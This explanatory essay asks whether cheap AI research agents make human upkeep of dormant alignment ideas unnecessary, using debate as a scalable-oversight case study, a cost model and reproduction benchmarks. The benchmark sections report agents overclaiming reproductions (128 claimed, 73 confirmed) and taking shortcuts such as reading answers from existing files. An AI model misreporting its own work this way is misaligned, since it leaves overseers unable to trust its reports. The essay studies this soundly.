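# AI-automated research and the cost of revisiting abandoned alignment ideas

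## What is an abandoned alignment idea, and what does revisiting one involve?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of it happens within research agendas, which are programmes of work that several people can share, each with a goal, a proposed route to that goal and a list of open problems. Alignment researchers have dropped many of these agendas. Some were wrong. A dormant agenda is one that nobody has shown to be mistaken but that almost nobody works on now, because its researchers left. Upkeep is the human effort that goes into keeping a dormant agenda understood and in working order.

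Research agents, AI systems that plan, code, run and interpret experiments with little human help, may change how much is worth spending on maintaining old ideas. If an agent can test an old idea for a small fraction of what a researcher's time costs, the field could perhaps leave the idea alone until there is a reason to return to it. Whether that works depends on why people dropped the idea and what testing it again involves.

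### Why researchers drop ideas

An experiment may fail because the idea is bad, in which case a repeat will fail too. But it may also fail when the idea works, perhaps because it had too few participants or a poorly chosen task. This is a false negative, and a better experiment can overturn it directly.

Sometimes the available models are too weak to test an idea properly. If a method needs two AI systems to argue well, we can learn little from testing it when no system can hold a conversation. Old results from such weak models are poor evidence about the idea itself, and the obvious remedy is to repeat the test on a newer model.

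A theoretical obstacle is harder to remove. This is an argument or proof that the method cannot do what its inventors hoped. An experiment cannot refute a valid proof, but it can show that the bad case is rare in practice, which may be enough to make the idea worth using. Removing the obstacle itself takes new theory, either a changed method or a more modest claim.

Some ideas are abandoned simply because researchers leave and funding ends. In those cases there is no negative result to overturn, and a new experiment can at most give someone a reason to return to the idea.

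### The history of debate

AI safety via debate is an alignment idea that has run into most of these problems and recovered. It is an imperfect example of an abandoned idea because researchers kept publishing on it, but its record is unusually complete.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In the debate game, two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Debate depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

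The theoretical case for debate came from computational complexity. Suppose the judge can only carry out checks that take polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A judge who checks answers directly can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two optimal debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is believed to be a far larger class. Debate helps because the judge only has to follow one path through the tree of possible arguments, and if both sides play perfectly, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

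Irving and colleagues wanted debates in natural language, but the dialogue models of 2018 were not good enough, so they used images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. They then had an honest debater and a liar, both of whom could see the whole image, take turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest side won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. The liar had to commit to a false digit before play began, and when the experimenters dropped this rule, the honest win rate fell to 74.4%. Others soon took up the experiment. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits Kovařík with using debate to train an image classifier.

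*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the obstacle, which appeared in debates between humans on physics questions. The team had closed a series of loopholes by changing the rules, then found one they could not close. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal error neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with a deliberately simple example, in which a primality test shows that a very large number is composite. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but working out which would mean making progress in factoring the number, which may be beyond any computer. The honest debater can therefore only object that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could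 make the same objection to a sound proof.

Barnes and Christiano wrote, "We don't have a fix", and were already thinking about other approaches. The PSPACE result had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters with ordinary limits, they concluded, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing resources.

Two experiments followed, and neither found a benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave human judges one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), from much the same group, added a round of counter-arguments. Under the simpler of two scoring schemes, judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw no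 arguments and 72.2% of the time when they had read both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group concluded that "debate is not a helpful format" for reading comprehension, though they allowed that it might help elsewhere.

About a year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion using questions from the same dataset. Parrish and colleagues had let judges look at the text for a limited time. Michael and colleagues hid it, apart from short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal, and let judges question the debaters and keep a debate going until they were satisfied. Judges reached 84% accuracy with skilled human debaters, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues suspect that the design changes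 explain the different outcome, but they did not test each change separately. The null result may still be correct for the short format that produced it.

The same paper contains a failure of the other sort. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, with 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. Michael and colleagues thought the model might not yet argue or deceive well enough, or that they had not prompted it well enough. Khan, Hughes and colleagues then got a positive result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and at each turn generated sixteen drafts and kept the most persuasive.

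| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model and the way of using it changed together, so we can't attribute the improvement to either alone. These experiments also didn't resolve the theoretical obstacle. Michael and colleagues saw no significant problems from obfuscated arguments, but their debates were about short stories, where a quotation can often settle the question.

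Theorists worked on the obstacle separately. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against a liar with exponentially more. But debaters must write out the full human-checkable argument, which defeats much of the purpose of debating. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores the step-by-step narrowing. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, the other assigns a probability to each, and the first must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. A liar who has hidden a flaw too well to find it herself cannot do this better than chance. This protection requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must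 not flip the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the guarantee and proved a limit on it. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob can pick a paper at random from her two thirds and catch a lie with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, one lie could decide the matter and Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive. In general, if ρ measures the sensitivity (4 in the two-thirds example), Bob catches a liar in a debate of d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so about ρ^d repetitions are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The paper also proves that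 no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a black box that can be queried but not looked inside. More experiments cannot move that limit, so doing substantially better requires changing the black-box assumption.

Researchers disagree about how much of the original problem the 2025 prover-estimator debate protocol solves. In comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but said she did not think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 report.

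Debate is an active field again. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined how debate training might support an argument that an AI agent will not sabotage research inside an AI company. In the accompanying forum post of the same title, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team made the remaining gaps one of its research agendas. By July 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) was describing debate as the predominant protocol in scalable oversight research. The evidence on its benefits is still unsettled. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when a weak judge uses debate to score a stronger model's answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which controls for what judges believed beforehand, finds a benefit for its 507 human participants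 but not for weaker AI judges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Human researchers reopened these ideas, and often they had worked on them before. Samuel Bowman co-authored both null results and both experiments that reversed them. Irving, who proposed debate at OpenAI, worked on the first theoretical repair at Google DeepMind and on the second at the UK AI Security Institute.

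### Three ways to revisit an experiment

Revisiting a dormant idea means testing it again, and the work varies considerably depending on the method. The 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues is a convenient example because they published their code.

Rerunning it means executing that code again, on the original models or on newer ones. For the half of the study with AI judges, this requires access to the language models, a budget for using them and repairs to whatever has broken since 2024. A newer judge may have read the public-domain science fiction behind the questions during training, so it might know the answers without any debate. Khan and colleagues guarded against this by also testing a judge that saw only the question and the answers, and a rerun has to include that check. The code cannot reproduce the half with human judges, for which the researchers recruited 30 people, kept 21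 and used more than a thousand hours of their time.

Scaling up means repeating the experiment with a larger model, more data or more compute, and someone must first decide what to enlarge. The debaters could be stronger, or could be trained to win through reinforcement learning, whereas Khan and colleagues only selected among drafts. The source could be a scientific literature instead of a story of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Making the judge stronger as well could defeat the purpose, since the experiment is about weak judges overseeing strong experts.

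Re-implementing the experiment means rebuilding it from its written description, without the original code. This requires writing new prompts and building a tool that checks quotations against the story, a model that ranks the sixteen drafts, and a routine that judges every debate twice with the debaters' order swapped, because AI judges favour certain positions in the order. If the rebuilt version fails, it can be hard to tell whether the idea or the rebuilding is at fault. For example, someone who rebuilt the 2018 experiment but overlooked its rule about committing to a false digit would have found debate much less impressive than it was.

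### What upkeep buys

Working code is the most visible result of upkeep. Researchers often release a paper's artifacts, meaning its code, data and trained model weights, but someone has to maintain the code after its release. Michael and colleagues published their debating platform and dataset after nearly a year of design, engineering and logistics, and anyone who wants to use them later has to keep them running or start again.

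Upkeep also retains people who remember why their predecessors made particular choices. Barnes and Christiano wrote down some of these reasons by listing the loophole behind each of their rules, so a newcomer can see, for instance, that debaters pay to choose the next point of dispute because a liar could otherwise prolong the debate forever. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that practitioners have not written it down. In the comments under the 2025 summary, Irving said that later oversight experiments had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes favoured using well-trained judges who engage deeply and demanding very high reliability. She explained that aiming only for a statistically significant gain over a baseline pushes experimenters towards many cheap, shallow examples. Irving recalled that this high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some of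 the later ones. In the same thread, a reader asked what happens if one debater can see a flaw that the other cannot. Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters of similar ability, and that his team had worked within that assumption for so many years that they had failed to state it.

Revisiting an idea also requires someone to notice that conditions have changed. The 2018 paper put off natural-language debate until models improved, so somebody had to remember that and judge when they had improved enough. People who pay this kind of attention also catch mistakes. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in how the main theorem in the first version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability. All three later worked on the 2026 protocol.

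An agent that reruns or rebuilds an experiment provides some of this upkeep, at a price we can compare with a researcher's salary. Which parts can it replace: the working code, the memory of why the code was written that way, or the person who sees that an old idea is worth another try?

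## When would cheap automated testing make human upkeep unnecessary?

Alignment researchers publish more ideas than anyone tests. One forum contributor has suggested collecting the experiment ideas on LessWrong, a discussion site where much informal alignment research appears, and telling an AI system to implement everything that looks doable. Competent researchers rarely want to sift through other people's rough ideas when they could be working on their own, so some easy successes may have been missed. Another contributor proposed a narrower search, in which a language model would read the whole archive and pick out ideas that are outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score the results.

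Together, the two proposals suggest an argument against upkeep, though neither is about upkeep itself. If agents will eventually test every old idea that looks feasible, funders don't need to pay anyone to maintain a dormant agenda in the meantime. This argument has several premises, some much safer to assume than others.

The case for replacing human upkeep with automated testing depends on two assumptions. The first is that upkeep takes a lot of time from people the field is short of, which it does. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who built research agents at Anthropic, say they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. The second is that some dormant ideas are worth reviving. Debate recovered after two null results, which suggests that some are.

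The agent's test must also require little human effort and computing time. Willison (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who says that a first answer to a research question now comes "basically for free, in terms of human effort". He used to build a rough experiment himself or ask a student to do it, but now he needs only a coding agent and a few days of GPU time. daily.dev's *Autoresearch on an old research idea* summarises another case, in which a developer gave an agent his own old machine-learning project. The agent ran 42 experiments in a day and cut the main error measure by 54%, with the largest gain coming from a bug it found.

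That developer still had his code, remembered the project and knew which number should go down. A forgotten idea has to survive in a form that an agent can use, and someone or something has to choose it. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the search. The project started from about 350 papers, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read and tag those that were clearly about AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. But this method under-represents blog posts and favours work connected to the starting set, so it could easily miss a neglected idea that appeared only on a forum.

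The agent must then judge the result correctly. The contributor who proposed mining LessWrong thought this sort of taste was a major obstacle, because an agent would have to fill in the details of a vague idea, change the idea on noticing a flaw, and decide which of thousands of results deserved a person's attention. One reader who had left Claude to work without feedback said it often tried a version of the idea that didn't matter and gave up when that failed, or simplified the experiment so much that a success proved nothing.

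Another reader objected that alignment needs a lot of conceptual progress before there are any implementation details for an agent to help with. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), where "conceptual research" means work that experiments and formal methods can do little to evaluate. People have to judge such work by thinking about it, which is a comparatively weak check. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if an AI system reports a gap in a paper, a person can usually confirm it, but nobody can easily confirm a report that nothing is missing. If an agent wrongly reported that an abandoned idea still doesn't work, the error would be similarly hard to catch, because few people would check a negative result about an idea they had already given up on.

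### A simple model

As a rough calculation, suppose a dormant idea works with probability p, and learning that it works would be worth V dollars to funders of alignment research. Before anyone tests it, the idea is worth pV dollars on average. For example, a 1% chance of $10 million and a 10% chance of $1 million are each worth $100,000.

A funder who chooses upkeep pays K to keep people on the idea and Ch for them to test it. If the idea works, they recognise this with probability rh. The funder's expected gain is

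pV·rh − K − Ch.

A funder who leaves the idea dormant pays only Ca, the cost of an agent's test. But the idea must survive in usable form (probability s), someone or something must choose it for testing (a), and the agent must recognise that it works (ra). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well. The expected gain is

pV·s·a·ra − Ca.

Upkeep is therefore the better choice when

pV(rh − s·a·ra) > K + Ch − Ca.

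The left side is the extra value of upkeep, and the right side is its extra cost. The figures below are illustrative. K would cover one researcher for three years at $200,000 a year.

| Quantity | Symbol | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping people on the idea | K | $600,000 |
| Cost of a human-run test | Ch | $150,000 |
| Cost of an agent's test | Ca | $5,000 |
| Chance that people recognise a working idea | rh | 0.8 |
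| Chance that a dormant idea survives | s | 0.6 |
| Chance that a surviving idea is chosen | a | 0.5 |
| Chance that the agent recognises a working idea | ra | 0.4 |

With these figures, s·a·ra is 0.12. The field would recover about one in eight working ideas if it left them dormant, compared with four in five through upkeep. Upkeep costs $745,000 more, so it breaks even when pV is about $1.1 million, which is $745,000 divided by the 0.68 difference in recovery rates. If an idea has a one-in-twenty chance of working, success would have to be worth about $22 million to justify upkeep.

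Making the agent's test completely free hardly changes the break-even point. The other probabilities matter more, especially in combination.

| Change to the illustrative figures | s·a·ra | Break-even pV |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.12 | $1,096,000 |
| Agent's test is free | 0.12 | $1,103,000 |
| s rises to 0.95 | 0.19 | $1,221,000 |
| a rises to 0.9 | 0.216 | $1,276,000 |
| ra rises to 0.8 | 0.24 | $1,330,000 |
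| s, a and ra all rise as above | 0.684 | $6,422,000 |

No single improvement raises the threshold much, because the field still loses most good ideas at some other step. When survival, selection and judgement all improve, the threshold rises to about $6.4 million, and upkeep makes sense only for exceptionally valuable ideas. If s·a·ra reached rh, upkeep would not be worth its cost at any value of V. With rh at 0.8, that would take a probability of about 0.93 at each of the three steps.

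People also return false negatives, so an rh of 0.8 may be too high. If rh were 0.5, the break-even pV would rise from $1.1 million to about $2 million.

Cheap testing helps most with ideas that nobody would pay to keep up and that would otherwise go untested. Upkeep beats doing nothing only when pV is above $937,500, but the agent's test is worth running from about $42,000. When pV is $100,000, for example, upkeep loses $670,000 on average, while the agent's test gains $7,000. Without agents, the sensible choice at that value would be to do nothing.

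When pV is $1 million, upkeep gains $50,000 and dormancy gains $115,000, but a little upkeep does better than either. If spending $20,000 to archive the code and record the reasons for the main design choices raises s from 0.6 to 0.95, the chance of recovering a working idea rises from 0.12 to 0.19. That increase is worth $70,000, or $50,000 after paying for the records. Such records would pay for themselves on any idea with a pV above about $286,000.

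### What the model leaves out

The model treats upkeep and agents as alternatives, but people who stay with an idea can use agents too. If their test cost $5,000 instead of $150,000, and they still recognised a working idea 80% of the time, upkeep would beat dormancy once pV reached about $880,000, compared with $937,500 without agents. Cheap testing can therefore strengthen the case for upkeep, provided that these people do improve the verdict.

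The calculation also leaves out deadlines. A result that arrives after a developer has decided whether to rely on a method may be worth very little. If there is a 50% chance that agents will reach a dormant idea too late, while a team already working on it would be in time, the break-even pV falls only from $1.1 million to $1.0 million with the original figures, but from $6.4 million to $1.6 million with the optimistic ones. As agents improve in other ways, the case for leaving an idea dormant therefore depends more on whether they will reach it in time.

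People who maintain an agenda also train newcomers and find errors in current work. If these benefits were worth half of K, the break-even pV would drop to about $650,000.

The model covers one idea at a time, although ideas depend on each other. One researcher might maintain three related agendas, which would cut K to $200,000 for each and the break-even pV to about $510,000. Agents' mistakes may also be related. If a hundred agents tend to misjudge the same kind of idea, running all of them gives that idea little more chance than running one. If two ideas solve the same problem, the second is worth less once the first works.

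V should therefore measure how much better off the field is with the old idea than with whatever it would have used instead. Anthropic (2026) reports that its alignment research agents did no better when they started from human ideas. If that holds more widely, agents might find good methods without the old ideas, and both upkeep and revisiting would be worth less. But Anthropic's agents worked on well-characterised alignment failures, which are a favourable case for an agent working alone.

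The model accounts for the good ideas that an agent misses but not the bad ones that it approves, which is perhaps its most serious omission. Suppose agents test 200 old ideas, of which 10 work. With ra at 0.4, they find 4. If they also approve one in ten of the 190 that don't work, they report 23 successes, of which 19 are false. Human tests of all 23 at $150,000 each would cost about $3.5 million, compared with $1 million for the agents' own tests. Skipping the human tests could be far worse. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce compelling but misleading safety assessments even when the agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

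### Earlier arguments for waiting

People in other fields have also asked whether to start work now or wait for better tools. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, answered the question for computing, in a half-joking paper that took them two days to write. They assumed Moore's law, which they stated as a doubling every 18 months in the computing power available at a given price. Suppose a calculation would take N months on today's best affordable machine. Someone who waits w months before buying a machine will finish after

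w + N·2^(−w/18) months.

The first month of waiting shortens an N-month calculation by about N·ln 2/18 months, so waiting saves time only if N is greater than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. A shorter calculation finishes soonest if it starts immediately. For a longer one, the best delay is 26·ln(N/26) months, after which the calculation itself takes 26 months. For example, the best delay for a 41.2-month calculation is a year, which brings the total time to about 38 months and saves a little over three months.

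Researchers took the rule seriously enough to cite it in real projects. *Computational Asteroseismology* (2001) mentions it when discussing a successor to the team's purpose-built parallel computer. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since the team finished that machine. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same calculation, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

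Alignment researchers are like the buyer of a computer, because AI companies will improve research agents whether or not anyone maintains a particular dormant agenda. But a dormant idea, unlike a calculation, can deteriorate during the wait. Suppose an idea's chance of survival falls by 10% a year. After five years s is 0.59, close to the figure in the model. Waiting another year improves the chance of recovering a working idea only if a·ra rises by more than 11%. Cheaper tests can't make up much of the difference, because Ca is already a small part of the calculation.

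*Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) applies the same reasoning to spaceflight. A ship that leaves today may arrive after a faster one that leaves later, so each generation has a reason to wait, which Kennedy called the incentive trap. He showed that with steady growth there is a best time to leave, after which waiting longer delays arrival. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his figures for Barnard's Star, six light years away. If growth continues at about 1.4% a year, travellers should leave in about 635 years, and the trip will take 145 years.

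These answers depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. In Kennedy's example, speeds double every 100 years. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that the speed of the fastest vehicles doubled every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 probe. If a journey would take 100 years with present technology, travelers should leave at once under Kennedy's rate but wait 33 years under Heller's. Kennedy also warned against waiting for a breakthrough, since leaving earlier may turn out better if growth rates change. For a dormant alignment idea, the relevant rate is how quickly agents improve at choosing and judging experiments, which is much harder to measure than the speed of a rocket.

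Waiting can also slow the progress that people are waiting for. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, recalled running a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 that a $400 home computer could later do in under two hours. But the reader had learned a good deal from writing and testing the code, and pointed out that if everyone waited for faster hardware, there would be no sales to pay for its development. Alignment researchers may have to build the tests that show whether an agent has judged an oversight method correctly, though they don't have to build the agents themselves. If too many of them wait, ra could stay low.

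Ethan Mollick's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (One Useful Thing, 2024) applied the argument to AI projects. Mollick had spent years building teaching games and the software for making them, then found that simple prompts to an AI system could do a huge amount of what the software did. He could have waited, but he thought that without those years he would never have been able to get an AI system to help him build a game. A reader added that a starship can't fit a new engine after it leaves, whereas a project already under way can switch to a new model and keep its data, its evaluations and its understanding of the problem. People who maintain an alignment agenda could do the same, so upkeep combined with agents looks better than upkeep alone.

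In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) called the main reason to delay work on threats that could destroy humanity's future "nearsightedness". It is hard to see what will help against a distant threat, so people who start specific research early may choose the wrong problem or struggle with something that later tools make easy. He thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much, in expectation, as the same research done later.

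Ord also thought that some work is more valuable early, including working out which direction to take, acquiring lasting skills, and attracting people and money. Keeping a specialist on one dormant agenda looks more like the specific research he would postpone, because the agenda may turn out not to matter. Training people to judge agents' results across many agendas fits his case for early work better, since their skills will be useful whichever ideas are revived.

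He gave another reason to start early, though he was less certain of it. Some research has to happen in stages, one after another. In work on debate, for example, theorists couldn't begin to repair the obfuscated arguments problem until experiments had exposed it. Agents might shorten each stage, but someone who picks up an undeveloped idea still has to go through the stages in order.

Ord was writing with decades in mind. Researchers in the survey he cited gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, though the most prominent ones said 2050. A shorter timeline reduces the benefit of waiting for a clearer view and leaves less time for research that has to happen in sequence. Research on debate, for example, took eight years to get from the original proposal to the 2026 proof of how far debate's guarantees can go.

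## How often do AI agents reproduce published experiments, and at what cost?

The cost model above relied on two guesses, that a test costs $5,000 and that an agent recognises a working idea 40% of the time. We can now check those guesses against several benchmarks that measure how often agents can repeat published machine-learning experiments. The comparison is rough, since repeating an experiment is only part of testing an idea, but an agent that can't reproduce a sound published result has in effect returned a false negative.

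### When the code already works

CORE-Bench (2024) tests the simplest kind of revisit, rerunning a paper's existing code. An agent receives the code and data and must run the code to answer questions about the results. At the hardest level, the only guide to running the code is its README, a file of short notes included with it. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code its creators knew would run.

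By 2026 the best agents could solve almost every task in the benchmark. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as an answer that an agent could read from an existing file without running anything. They repaired the benchmark and added new tasks, but scores stayed high. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, and several using OpenAI models each solved 38.

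These scores depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only 51% through CORE-Agent, the program Opus 4.6 used to get its perfect score. The agents also judged their own work poorly. When Nadgir and colleagues ran five of them repeatedly, 93% of attempts succeeded, but the agents' average stated confidence was 32%. No agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

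The same team ran a small randomised trial in which people reproduced results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers. Working with an agent more than halved the time they needed. The actual time saved was probably greater, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the work was finished.

PaperBench (2025) tests re-implementation by having agents replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) without the authors' code. A language model graded the attempts against detailed rubrics that the original authors helped write. An agent earns credit for each part it gets right, so its score doesn't measure how many papers it reproduced. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE-Bench as effectively saturated but makes no such claim about PaperBench, which it places at the opposite extreme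 because agents start with no code.

### Papers as their authors left them

Someone who revisits an old idea has to work with whatever its authors released. RECLAIM recreates that situation with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, grouped into tiers by what was released. Run-tier papers come with code, data and trained weights, so an agent can rerun the experiment. Retrain-tier papers lack the weights, so the agent must first train the model. Reimplement-tier papers have public datasets but no code, so the agent has to build the method from its description.

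For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues set one target result in advance, usually from the cheapest experiment that supported the paper's central claim. For example, one paper describes a way to adapt a model that matches images with text, and the agent had to reach the reported accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite photographs. The agent was shown the target but had to work out the experimental settings from the paper. Where a paper reported a single figure and no tolerance, the agent's result had to be within 5% of that figure. For other targets, the agent had to beat a baseline or pass a threshold.

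Each attempt had a fixed budget of up to 96 H100-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip). Afterwards another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, audited the logs and the saved outputs. It treated the agent's report as unverified, traced each number to the command that produced it, and recalculated results where the evidence was unclear. An agent that copied a number from the paper scored zero.

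Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's "reproduced" verdicts matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean no missed successes and no false ones. The success counts are therefore estimates too, though probably much more accurate than the agents' own.

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | Cost per run | Cost per confirmed reproduction |
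|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | $13.66 | $50 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | $18.56 | $80 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | $10.45 | $80 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | $6.17 | $61 |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | $12.21 | $66 |

The best reproduction rates were 41% with everything released (the Run tier), 27% without weights (the Retrain tier) and 15% without code. Each agent tried each paper only once, and each tier has only 33 or 34 papers, so small differences mean little, but DeepSeek's fall from 41% to 12% is too large to dismiss as chance. Missing weights seem to matter less than missing code, since the other three agents did about as well in the Retrain tier as in the Run tier.

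In the Retrain tier, the DeepSeek and Muse Spark agents each achieved at least a partial result on about two thirds of the papers. A partial result may be enough for someone deciding whether an old idea deserves more attention.

Salunkhe and colleagues left Claude, GPT and Gemini models out of RECLAIM because of their cost, so its results don't show how well frontier models perform. Three of the four agents used models with openly released weights, and the fourth used a model from Meta. The near-perfect CORE-Bench scores suggest that frontier models would do better in the Run tier, but we can't infer by how much, because CORE-Bench includes only code that is known to run. The scores are even weaker evidence of how well frontier models would rebuild a method without code.

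People don't always succeed without the code either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 project in which Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. He tried different papers and used a different standard of success, so the gap between his 64% and the agents' 15% is only a rough guide to how far these agents trail a persistent person.

### What $66 buys

The costs cover the agent's tokens at list prices and its GPU time at $2 an hour. GPU time made up 78% of the total, so using a more expensive model would raise the cost of a run by less than the difference in token prices. If a frontier model used as many tokens as Muse Spark at ten times the price per token, a run would cost about $84.

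The figures leave out the audit and the human work of choosing targets and checking what was released with each paper. At the salary of $200,000 a year assumed earlier, a researcher's time costs about $100 an hour, so an hour spent checking a run would cost eight times as much as the run.

Suppose agents recognise a working idea only as often as the best agent in RECLAIM reproduced Reimplement-tier papers, which it had to do without code. Then ra in the cost model falls from 0.4 to 0.15, and a field that leaves its ideas dormant recovers about one working idea in 22, down from one in eight. But a run cost $12.21, much less than the model assumed, so the test is worth buying for any idea with a pV above about $270, down from about $42,000 under the earlier figures.

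A low price also makes repeated attempts affordable. If every attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a vague description will mislead the same agent again. RECLAIM used single attempts, so it didn't measure how much repetition helps. Someone would also have to work out which of the five results to believe.

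### Why the agents failed

Most failed attempts did not run out of compute. They used an average of 29% of their GPU budgets, and all the attempts together used 1,888 of the 10,208 hours available. In the group of papers that needed the most compute, agents used about 6% of their budgets and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers that need more compute are also more complicated to reproduce.

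The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46, the agent ran the wrong experiment. In 38, it measured the wrong released artifact, sometimes partly because the release was inconsistent with the paper. For seven papers, the released files gave a different setting from the one in the paper. The two stronger agents skipped checks less often than the two weaker ones, but they measured the wrong artifact just as often.

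A further 76 attempts followed the paper faithfully and still missed the target. Nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines, so these misses could come from agents' errors, from chance variation between training runs, or from errors in the papers, in which case the agents' results may be correct.

Successful agents tended to stay close to the original work. They ran the paper's main script in 58 of the 73 confirmed reproductions, while agents that failed ran it in 160 of the 299 failures that the team classified. When successful agents had to rebuild something, they checked it against a figure in the paper before using compute on it.

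The agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73. These totals understate the disagreement because the agents erred in opposite directions. MiniMax claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. Counted agent by agent, at least 63 of the 128 claims failed the audit, and DeepSeek left at least eight successes unclaimed. For an abandoned idea, an unclaimed success could be the worse mistake, since a reported failure is less likely to be checked again.

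### Two thousand papers in nineteen days

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a larger and much less controlled exercise. It invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes how participants published logbooks of their experiments, including simplifications and failures, and an automated judge checked them. The company gave GPU credit to 750 participants and the rest had to find their own, so there is no cost per paper to compare with RECLAIM's.

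*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge accepted at least one claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because artifacts were missing or the agent tested the claim only on a small scale.

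The agents found some real errors, including a flawed theorem and a paper whose code optimised a different quantity from the one in its theory. Several authors confirmed the problems and began corrections. But some of the agents' refutations were wrong, and short runs missed counterexamples that took time to emerge. Abid concludes that people still need to look for flawed assumptions and interpret behaviour that appears only in long experiments.

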